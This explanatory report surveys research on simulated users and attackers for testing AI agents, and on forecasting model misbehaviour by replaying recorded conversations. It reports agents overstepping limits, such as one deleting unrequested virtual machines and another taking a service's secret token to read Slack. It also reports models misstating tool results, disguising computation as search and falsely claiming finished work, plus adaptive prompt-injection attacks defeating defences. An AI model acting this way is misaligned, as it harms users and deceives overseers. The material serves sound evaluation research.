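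The simulated customer made errors in 16% of these phone-support conversations, compared with 40% of retail conversations, in which it had no tools. Agents' success rates fell by about 20 percentage points when they had to guide the customer instead of operating the phone themselves. A test without a customer would have missed that weakness. But the phone constrains only what the customer can observe and do, and the language model still determines other traits, such as the customer's patience.

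*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) models what the user wants, starting from recordings of developers working with coding agents. The developers' messages were replies to the agent in the recording, so a set of language models converts the recording into a list of intents, such as fixing a bug or explaining why a test fails. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it and may have conditions under which the developer raises or drops it.

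During a replay, every intent has one of five states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Blocked | Its conditions have not yet occurred |
| Open | The simulated developer may now mention it |
| Raised | The simulated developer has mentioned it |
| Dropped | It no longer applies |
| Abandoned | The agent has stopped making progress and the developer has given up |

After each agent turn, a language model judges which criteria and conditions the agent has met. The simulator then updates the states, and a model writes the next message in the original developer's style. If the real developer complained that the agent had committed code too early, the simulated developer repeats the complaint only to agents that also commit too early.

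Kim and colleagues tested this on 89 recorded sessions. They replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions the real developer had objected to and another told to avoid them. With a good simulated developer, the second agent should score higher. The score for a replay was the share of goals met, multiplied by (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1). For example, if an agent met 80% of the goals and the simulated developer sent seven messages where the real one had sent three, the score would be 0.8 × 4/8 = 40%.

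When SWE-WhatIf simulated the developer, the agent that avoided the objectionable actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. With a competing simulator, which chooses when to send the recorded developer's messages, it won 55.6%, which was not significantly better than chance. The two simulators were almost equally good at reproducing the real developer's next message, scoring 53.2 and 51.3 out of 100 for similarity. The difference appeared only when the agent departed from what the recorded agent had done. The competing simulator then had no suitable message, and in 96% of replays it at some point accepted the agent's work or told it to carry on. SWE-WhatIf did so in 6%, though in 52% it asked for extra work the real developer never requested.

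The intents still come from a single recording. If a new agent deletes a folder of unrelated files, and the recorded agent did nothing similar, the list may have no criterion covering the deletion, so the simulated developer may not object. SWE-WhatIf therefore seems better at checking whether a new agent repeats known annoyances than at finding new ones. In a separate study, 14 of 16 developers changed their ranking of three agents after reading simulated replays of their own sessions, but the study did not establish that the new rankings were more accurate.

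### What happened when people played the customers

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. They measured difficulty by running the retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. Each participant did four of the 18 tasks with the same GPT-4o agent.

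The agent's success rate depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who updated the agent and the simulated customer together could easily mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

On the 18 selected tasks, the success rate in simulation was 50%, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers from every level of difficulty. With American participants it was 45.2%. These overall rates were close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. With the participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that it had never completed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those that it had completed in three of five runs. The average absolute error across the six levels was 15.1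 points.

The way the researchers sorted the tasks probably explains part of the error on the hardest ones. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. So some tasks in the 0% group were probably possible in simulation, and a fresh set of simulated runs would also have scored above zero. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, because it would tend to move that group up towards the average of about 68% for all retail tasks. But each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could have greatly affected either result.

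The simulator's accuracy also depended on who the customer was. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A single simulated customer cannot reveal a gap between groups of users, even if it matches the average closely.

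Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with a newer agent. In all 165 tasks, the customers were played by 451 people in the United States, with three people per task, and by 31 language models. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users, apparently because those models were bad at following the task's instructions.

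Zhou and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to simulated customers who are too cooperative, and their measurements of how the customers wrote support this. For example, 29% of human messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and to look for another approach when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to complain.

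| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 retail, balanced by difficulty | 165 retail and airline |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated customers | 50% on the same tasks | Up to 77.8% |
| Direction of error | Too low on the hardest tasks, too high on moderate ones | Too high for most general-purpose models |

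Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and usually too easy to serve. Their results differ on hard tasks, where Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underestimated the agent. The mix of tasks may explain much of this difference. In their sample, the agent never completed one sixth of the tasks in simulation, and the 30.8-point underestimate on those tasks lowered the overall simulated rate by about 5 points. If such tasks made up 5% of a benchmark, the same error would lower the overall rate by only 1.5 points, and overestimates elsewhere could easily outweigh it. A stronger agent would also leave fewer tasks in the hardest group. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by running both agents with the same people on the same tasks.

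Zhou and colleagues also compared separate groups of human participants with each other and found that success rates differed by an average of 8.1 points across levels of difficulty. The average difference between people and simulated customers was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for the newer GPT-5.1. By this measure, the best simulated customers come close to predicting how often an agent will succeed with a new group of people, but a more capable model does not necessarily simulate customers better.

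The human results in both studies are an imperfect standard for two reasons. First, the participants were playing a part. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people but 40% of those with simulated customers. Some participants may have misread their instructions, a mistake that real customers would not make because they have their own requests. Second, the results from τ-bench's grader often differed from the participants' own judgements. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered 71% of the conversations graded as failures to be successful, and 33% of those graded as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Even if a simulated customer perfectly reproduced the official scores, those scores would therefore reveal little about whether real customers got what they wanted.

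### Realistic speech and realistic failures

An obvious remedy is to make simulated customers write more like people. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) extracted 7,275 profiles from real conversations with chatbots. Each profile contains instructions such as "Use 'hmm' or 'ahh' to indicate thinking or hesitation", usually with examples from the user's own messages. A language-model judge found that simulated and real users matched in 45.3% of comparisons with the profiles, up from 24.2% without them. Without the profiles, the match rate for style was only 6% to 8%.

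The profiles lowered agents' average success on τ-bench by 3.2 points for airline tasks and 3.5 for retail, but the effect varied widely. When gpt-oss-20b played the customer, the profiles raised success by 7.3 points on airline tasks and lowered it by 15.5 on retail. Zhu and colleagues attribute the average decline to a more realistic test. However, no people did the same tasks for comparison, so the decline could equally come from simulated customers who had become unrealistically difficult.

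They also found that short emotional instructions can distort a test. Some models overact when told to be sad or angry, and even add stage directions such as "sniffling". When the researchers removed such instructions from τ-bench's retail tasks, like the remark that the water-bottle customer is "in debt and sad today", the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer rose from 60.5% to 77.2%.

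Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tested directly whether simulated customers that resemble people also produce the same failures as people. They took 483 of the human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues and had several kinds of simulated customer attempt the same tasks with the same agent. They compared how often the agent succeeded, whether the customer or the agent was to blame for each failure, and what kind of mistake the agent made.

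CUE, the paper's own method, converts a conversation into a list of numbers representing the user's behaviour, then converts that list into written instructions for a language model. Training used about 170,000 conversations and contrasted what people wrote with what ordinary simulators would have written in their place. Training used no information about whether agents succeeded. The table shows the results when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer. PPol, a rival method, searches for personas that make conversations more realistic.

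| Customer's persona | How easily a judge spotted the simulation (lower is better) | Error in success rate | Error in the share of failures due to the customer | Agreement on the agent's type of mistake (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 21 points | 12 points | 0.14 |
| PPol | 0.17 | 34 points | 67 points | 0.09 |
| RealUserSim | 0.32 | 32 points | 62 points | 0.06 |
| CUE | 0.14 | 12 points | 6 points | 0.22 |

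PPol's customers were much harder to tell from people than customers with no persona, but they predicted the agent's failures much less accurately. CUE did well on both measures here, but less well when other models played the customer. With Llama 3.1 8B, using no persona gave a more accurate success rate than CUE did, and with GPT-5.4 Mini the two were about equal. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for GPT-5-mini to correct the differences they had found, some features of its writing became more human, but its average error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

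Even CUE's agreement with people about the type of mistake is low. The measure covers only cases where the agent was to blame for failing both the person and the simulation of that person. Two people doing the same task might also cause different mistakes, and Kantharuban and Mueller do not report how often that happens. CUE was better at reproducing the overall mix of mistakes. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, 18% of the agent's failures would have had to change type to match the mix seen with people. A developer could reasonably use such a simulator to estimate which mistakes will be common, but not to predict what will go wrong with a particular customer. CUE had also processed each person's finished conversation before imitating that person, so these results do not show how well it would predict failures in a new agent.

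Simulated customers can also react as real ones do while their writing remains easy to recognise as artificial. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes an experiment in which people shopped for clothes with either a helpful agent or a deliberately confusing one. A simulated shopper given only general instructions stayed polite and patient with the confusing agent. Two others, which learned from people's conversations with the helpful agent, showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions with the confusing one, as people did. A trained classifier could still identify nearly all of the simulated conversations.

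This result is more encouraging for fitted simulators than that of the weather model, which could not forecast a Category 5 storm after its developers removed strong cyclones from its training data. One possible reason is that the underlying language model had already learned about annoyed customers from other text. If so, the situation wasn't new to the shoppers, and the result doesn't show that they would cope with behaviour absent from all of their training.

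Scores for realism can miss basic faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, for example by giving them the wrong goal, making them stop early or telling them to favour one agent. They then applied four existing sets of quality measures to see which faults lowered the scores. Three of the sets detected five or six of the ten faults, and the fourth, adapted from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, detected none. No set detected favouritism, although it changed which agents came out ahead, and some combined scores rose when the simulated users accepted broken work. The paper's own measures detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence of their quality because the researchers designed them with these gaps in mind.

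Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. One simulator best resembled the users, but a different one best reproduced a reference ranking of agents. To predict failures, it is therefore sensible to test whether agents fail with a simulated user as they do with people. That requires at least some conversations with people, the expense that simulated users are meant to avoid. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and level of difficulty.

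### When a new agent changes the user

Developers often use simulated customers to compare two versions of an agent. They use the same customer description for both and attribute any difference in the results to the agent. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reasoning can fail because the language model simulating the customer may play a different person for each version.

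Suppose a language model simulates a user described only as a 30-year-old man, and two health coaches each talk to him. The first uses technical language about exercise, and the second speaks in general terms. The model writes a plausible continuation of each conversation, and in its training data people who discuss exercise in technical terms are often serious athletes. So it may simulate an athlete with the first coach and someone less active with the second. If the second user reports being happier, the cause may be a better coach or a user who is easier to please.

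Lin and colleagues call this user drift. It can be written as

average result with agent a = Σ (result for user type x with agent a) × (share of type x, given agent a).

In a randomised trial with people, the second factor is the same for both agents, because talking to an agent cannot change who somebody already was. In a simulation it can differ. For example, imagine that patient customers are satisfied 80% of the time and impatient ones 40% of the time, whichever agent they get, and that real customers are half patient and half impatient. Both agents then satisfy 60% of real customers. If the simulator plays a patient customer 70% of the time with agent A but only 30% of the time with agent B, the simulated results are

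A: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%

B: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%.

The simulation shows a 16-point advantage for A that does not exist. Running more simulated conversations would only make the false result look more certain.

Lin and colleagues detect drift by asking the simulated user about things the agent could not have changed. In one experiment, simulated users discussed a book or film with an agent that spoke either well or badly of it, and were then asked about their race, citizenship and politics. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the model is simulating different people. The answers differed for most models, by varying amounts. In the film experiment, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little drift, perhaps because they are worse at inferring unstated facts about a person, in which case better models may drift more.

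The remedy is to specify more facts about the user in advance. Lin and colleagues asked the simulated user for additional details, chose one answer at random, added it to the description for both conditions and repeated the experiment. Details relevant to the subject usually reduced the drift. General details such as income and education, which researchers most often include in personas, sometimes increased it. The procedure made little difference for one model, GPT-OSS-20B.

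In training, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) keeps the persona the same within each group of conversations whose scores it compares, so that an assistant does not score worse just because it got an impatient user. Lin's results suggest that using the same written persona may not be enough. Stored state gives firmer protection to the facts it covers. The phone in τ²-bench starts with the same settings whichever agent is being tested, and the agent's tone cannot change them. A simulated user's patience and expertise are not recorded in this way unless a designer adds them to the stored state.

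### Attackers

Some tests need simulated people who respond to a security risk, such as an employee who receives a suspicious link or an open-source maintainer asked to accept an agent's code. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with the results of 15 published studies of people. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer and larger models were not reliably better.

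Some of the behaviour scores exceeded 95, but a simulation can score that highly by exaggerating a modest human tendency, because the formula doesn't include the size of the effect in people. For r between 1 and 100, the score is 50 + 50 × ln r / ln 100, where r is how many times as common an action is under one condition as under another. A simulation in which the condition makes no difference therefore scores 50, and a score of 95 requires the action to be about 63 times as common.

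Designers can simulate an attacker in three main ways. They can use a fixed set of attacks, recorded in advance like the traffic in some driving simulators. They can replay the methods of known attackers step by step, as security teams do in adversary emulation. Or they can build an adaptive attacker with a goal and a limited number of attempts. An adaptive attacker keeps track of what it has tried and uses the target's responses to choose what to do next, so its behaviour depends on the defence even if a language model makes the individual choices.

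The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is much larger than any error in the studies of simulated customers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates close to zero, typically against fixed attacks or weak automated ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences for agents, and its attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every one.

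A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defence will hold. The developers of a defence can usually see the well-known attacks in advance, and may unintentionally tune the defence to stop them. Replaying the methods of past attackers has a similar weakness, because those attackers chose their methods to suit other targets. Both approaches are still useful for checking that an update has not reintroduced a vulnerability that developers had already fixed, because they repeat exactly the same test each time.

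Repeated attempts matter even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ᵏ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a blocked message 200 times may achieve nothing, but an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it against many targets. Feedback usually helps the attacker further, so for varied attempts the table may well overstate the strength of the defence.

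A simulated customer should behave like typical users, because the developer wants to know how often ordinary conversations go wrong. A simulated attacker tests whether a determined attacker could succeed, since a single success may cause serious harm. It doesn't need to be typical or even resemble a person, and if it is more capable than any real attacker, the result is cautious.

That answer can be too pessimistic because researchers often give an adaptive attacker detailed knowledge of the defence and many attempts, whereas a company might suspend an account after ten suspicious requests. In the example above, that limit would reduce the chance of a successful attack from one account to 18%, but an attacker with 20 accounts could still make 200 attempts. An environment can model account limits, monitoring and the cost of opening new accounts as ordinary software with stored state, so that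 these rules determine the attacker's budget and the tester doesn't have to pick a number. Testers still need information from outside the test about how many people will attack and how much they are willing to spend.

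## Replaying recorded conversations to forecast failure rates

A developer with an existing product can test a new model on recorded messages from real people instead of simulated ones. OpenAI uses this method, called deployment simulation, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared the forecasts with the failure rates the company measured after release, so the method can be scored much like a weather forecast.

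### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

Suppose the current model is Y and the company wants to release model X. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives the prefix, and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next response to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
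3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list, and add any that turn up.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with X and compare the results.

Let r(X → Y) be the share of responses that show a particular failure when X responds to prefixes of conversations with Y, and let r(X) be the share when people use X. The forecast is that r(X) will equal r(X → Y). If GPT-5.4 responds to 1,000,000 prefixes of conversations with GPT-5.2 and 17 of its responses show the failure, r(5.4 → 5.2) is 1.7 per 100,000.

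Williams and colleagues mostly measure the error of a forecast as a ratio, always dividing the larger rate by the smaller:

error factor = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

A perfect forecast has a factor of 1. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 turns, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have a factor of 1.5. A ratio works well here because an error of 10 per 100,000 is small for a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 but large for one that occurs once per 100,000.

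GPT-5 Thinking, a language model, graded the responses both before and after release. This makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader never recognised a certain kind of deception, the forecast and the measured rate would both be zero, and the forecast would look perfect.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Its forecasts therefore apply to ordinary chat, but many of the agents developers most want to test are used in the settings it excluded.

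### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Some were disallowed content, such as harassment, and others were deceptive or unhelpful actions, such as inventing the result of a tool call. OpenAI first registered forecasts in March 2026, before the model's release. The main results use a second set, which OpenAI registered on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. By then the model had been released, but no one on the team looked at the measured rates until the next day.

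Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. The first was OpenAI's existing evaluation, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave and covers nine kinds of disallowed content. The second assumed that each failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

Deployment simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Four of these cases come from GPT-5.4, where deployment simulation was right in all four and Challenging Prompts in two. The other nine come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which the team made its predictions after the fact.

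Two details make deployment simulation's advantage look smaller. Challenging Prompts found no extremist content from any of the models, so it predicted no change in extremism at all three releases, which counted as three errors in the comparison. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. A developer also cannot know before release which failures will change by a factor of 1.5, so the results across all 27 cases, including small changes, are probably a better guide to how far they can trust a predicted direction. Deployment simulation was right in 20 of those cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

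Forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 across all the releases. But for GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median of about 1.5 both for deployment simulation and for the assumption that nothing changes. Deployment simulation was wrong by a factor of more than 2 for five of the 20 failures, compared with seven for the simpler assumption, but its worst error was much larger.

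The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 turns:

| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
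| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast in the first row was a success. The rate of misstated tool results more than tripled, and a developer who looked only at the previous model would have had no warning. The simulation did worst on calculator hacking, where its forecast was off by a factor of 21. Assuming no change from the previous model would have been off by a factor of only about 3.

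For its formal test, the team scored each forecast by the probability it had assigned to the observed counts. Deployment simulation scored better than the no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 failures but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the hypothesis that deployment simulation is more accurate. A few common failures dominate this average. The poor forecasts in the last two rows of the table worsened it more than the excellent forecast in the first row improved it.

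Deployment simulation beat Challenging Prompts on average (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes and says this result should not count as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

The no-change assumption is hard to improve on because many rates barely change between models. Deployment simulation had the smaller error in 3 of the 9 cases where the failure rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and in 8 of the 11 where it changed more. Simulation seems to add a roughly fixed amount of error, which is worth accepting only when the rate has changed. A developer could reasonably start from the previous rate and investigate if simulation gives a very different one.

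### Calculator hacking as a new failure

Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic from the four models they studied. This was calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic in its browser and passes it off as a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and their automated audit found it when they simulated that model's release using conversations with GPT-5.

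This shows that replaying recorded conversations can reveal failures that are absent from the recordings. GPT-5 did not have the habit of using a browser as a calculator, so the old conversations contained no examples of it. The new model did this when given the same ordinary requests, so the failure appeared without anyone having to write a test for it.

However, OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking when it ran this audit. The team calls the result limited evidence because it is based on one relatively common behaviour. The GPT-5.4 test could not add to this evidence, because the audit of real conversations with that model found no new kind of failure that a simulation could have caught or missed. The only evidence that deployment simulation finds unanticipated failures in chat is therefore the retrospective result on calculator hacking.

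An audit can work even if the simulated rate is far too low, because it needs only enough examples for someone to notice a pattern. The poor forecast for GPT-5.4 therefore does not count against this success.

### Errors from the environment and from old prefixes

A forecast can be wrong for two reasons. The simulated environment may differ from the real one, for example in its tools or in the settings used to run the model. Or the old prefixes may differ from the conversations that people have with the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations:

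| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| r(5.4 → 5.4) and r(5.4) | The environment | Environment error |
| r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4 → 5.4) | The source of the prefixes | Prefix error |
| r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4) | Both | Full forecast error |

The two errors multiply to give the full one:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)].

These errors can also partly cancel. Suppose a failure occurs 40 times per 100,000 turns in deployment, but only 20 times when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, because the simulated browser works differently. Suppose also that GPT-5.2's users made more of the requests that trigger the failure, so using the older prefixes raises the simulated rate to 30. The full error factor is then 40/30, or 1.33. If engineers fixed the simulated browser but kept the older prefixes, the forecast would rise to 60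 and the error factor to 1.5. Improving one part of the simulation would make the forecast worse, as can happen with tuned climate models.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 (21 / 2.5).

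Slightly outdated users did little harm, while errors in the software around the model did a lot. This may not favour mechanistic modelling, even though a developer can run that software instead of imitating it. Williams and colleagues suspect that the errors arose because they generated the simulated responses through a different sampling pipeline (the software that feeds conversations to the model and collects its output) from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this. If they are right, the problem was closer to a wrong setting than to a missing model of how tools behave, and an environment built from databases and running services would have had the same fault if it had used the same pipeline.

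The pipeline is probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, describes a repeat of the environment check on GPT-5.5 after major changes to the simulation. The median error factor was 1.2 for disallowed content, and most of the differences could be due to chance. For misaligned behaviour it was 1.5, and several differences were unlikely to be due to chance. Misaligned behaviour includes the failures that involve tools, so imperfect tools may still be part of the problem, although the card does not identify the cause.

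Many of these failures are rare, so chance affects the comparisons. If a failure has the same true rate in simulation and in real use, and each sample contains about five cases of it, the two measured rates can easily differ by a factor of 2. About one time in ten, they will differ by a factor of more than 2.8.

The decomposition therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that developers should run the model through the same software that serves real users. It doesn't show that simulated users need internal mechanisms, because the users in this test were recordings and caused only a small part of the largest errors.

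Prefix error may also be reducible. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI had sampled prefixes from a long period, and the team now thinks the most recent conversations would have been better. Some of the weekly variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions.

### Later forecasts in system cards

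OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts when it releases a model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared one simulation with another instead of comparing a simulation with real use:

predicted change = r(5.6 → 5.5) / r(5.5 → 5.5).

The error cancels out of this ratio if the environment halves the rate of a failure for both models, but not if it affects them differently, for example because only one model has a behaviour that depends on the browser.

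OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. It also forecast that the model would misrepresent its work as complete about 30% less often. The simulation produced no calculator hacking, and the audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce it at most 10% of the time, and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce up to two such results on average, even if nothing had changed.

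According to the card, OpenAI could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the measured rates because it had changed the simulation too much since publishing them. A developer that changes its method with every release may never collect enough comparable forecasts to know how good the method is.

OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents by replaying its own employees' tasks, with a language model supplying the tool results. OpenAI grades the severity of failures from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real use showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The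 agent could not find them, so it chose three others, stopped the work running on them and removed files.

This is some of the best evidence that replay can forecast serious failures by agents. But some of the prefixes came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made forecasting easier than it would have been with only the previous model's conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-5.6 Sol's responses to the same 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, and its reasoning more often showed signs that it had recognised a test. OpenAI published these figures with the release, so they are a forecast that real use has yet to confirm.

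In one flagged case, an employee had asked for help with duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Someone writing a test of credential theft might not have thought to start with a complaint about notifications, but the ordinary recordings included one.

### Public conversations as a substitute

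Researchers outside the company cannot use its private recordings. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public alternative, WildChat. It contains conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the company's private records.

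Forecasts based on WildChat were informative, even though the dataset is a poor match for current use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

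So even recordings that are neither recent nor realistic provide some information. They can still be used to rank failures roughly by frequency when the users are very different, probably because much of the misbehaviour depends more on the model than on the details of the request. But the forecasts become imprecise. Across all five models, 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which would not be much help in deciding whether a failure was rare enough to accept.

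The forecasts were worst for six failures related to agents' work, such as misstating tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. A few rates close to zero may have inflated that figure, which is hard to reconcile with the average error factor of 3.6 they give for misaligned behaviour overall. But the forecasts for these failures were also significantly worse on a second measure, designed for rare events. This may be because conversations without tools contain few situations in which a model could misuse one.

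They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. This is surprising because the WildChat prompts are mostly everyday requests, while Petri uses invented high-stakes situations.

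Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may detect a general tendency that also appears when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults such as overconfidence. The second explanation seems at least as likely. If newer models do better on both tests, release date alone could also explain much of the agreement. In any of these cases, ranking models in the same order on both tests does not show that WildChat could be used to forecast a rare and serious failure.

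### Failures too rare to sample

Replay can count only failures that occur in the sample. As with repeated attacks, the chance that a failure with probability p appears at least once in n independent conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, this gives:

| Conversations replayed | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
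| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |

A developer who replays a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in every 10 million. If the service handles 100 million conversations a day, that failure will occur about ten times on the first day after release.

If the developer finds no cases in a million conversations, it can still be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 per million, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be about 5%. But 3 per million is 30 times the rate in the example. In its June announcement, OpenAI said the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

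A new kind of failure has to appear more than once before an audit can identify it as a pattern. In the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that their audit would always recognise a new failure that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 turns. A failure with a true rate of 1 in 35,000 turns would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. On that assumption, they claimed to rule out new failures only above roughly that rate.

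Oversampling risky conversations can help measure rare failures. Suppose the 1-in-10-million failure occurs only when people discuss medication doses, and these discussions make up 1% of conversations. Within that group the rate is 1 in 100,000, so a million replayed conversations about doses would contain about ten cases. Multiplying the measured rate by 1% would then give the overall rate. But the developer has to know which conversations are risky, so this works better for estimating the rate of a suspected failure than for finding one nobody has thought of.

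### Reactions and uses missing from the recordings

Deployment simulation generates only one response per prefix, so it doesn't have to predict the user's next message. This avoids the problem Kim and colleagues found when a simulator could send a new coding agent only a recorded developer's messages. It also means the method cannot directly show a failure that develops over several turns with the new model.

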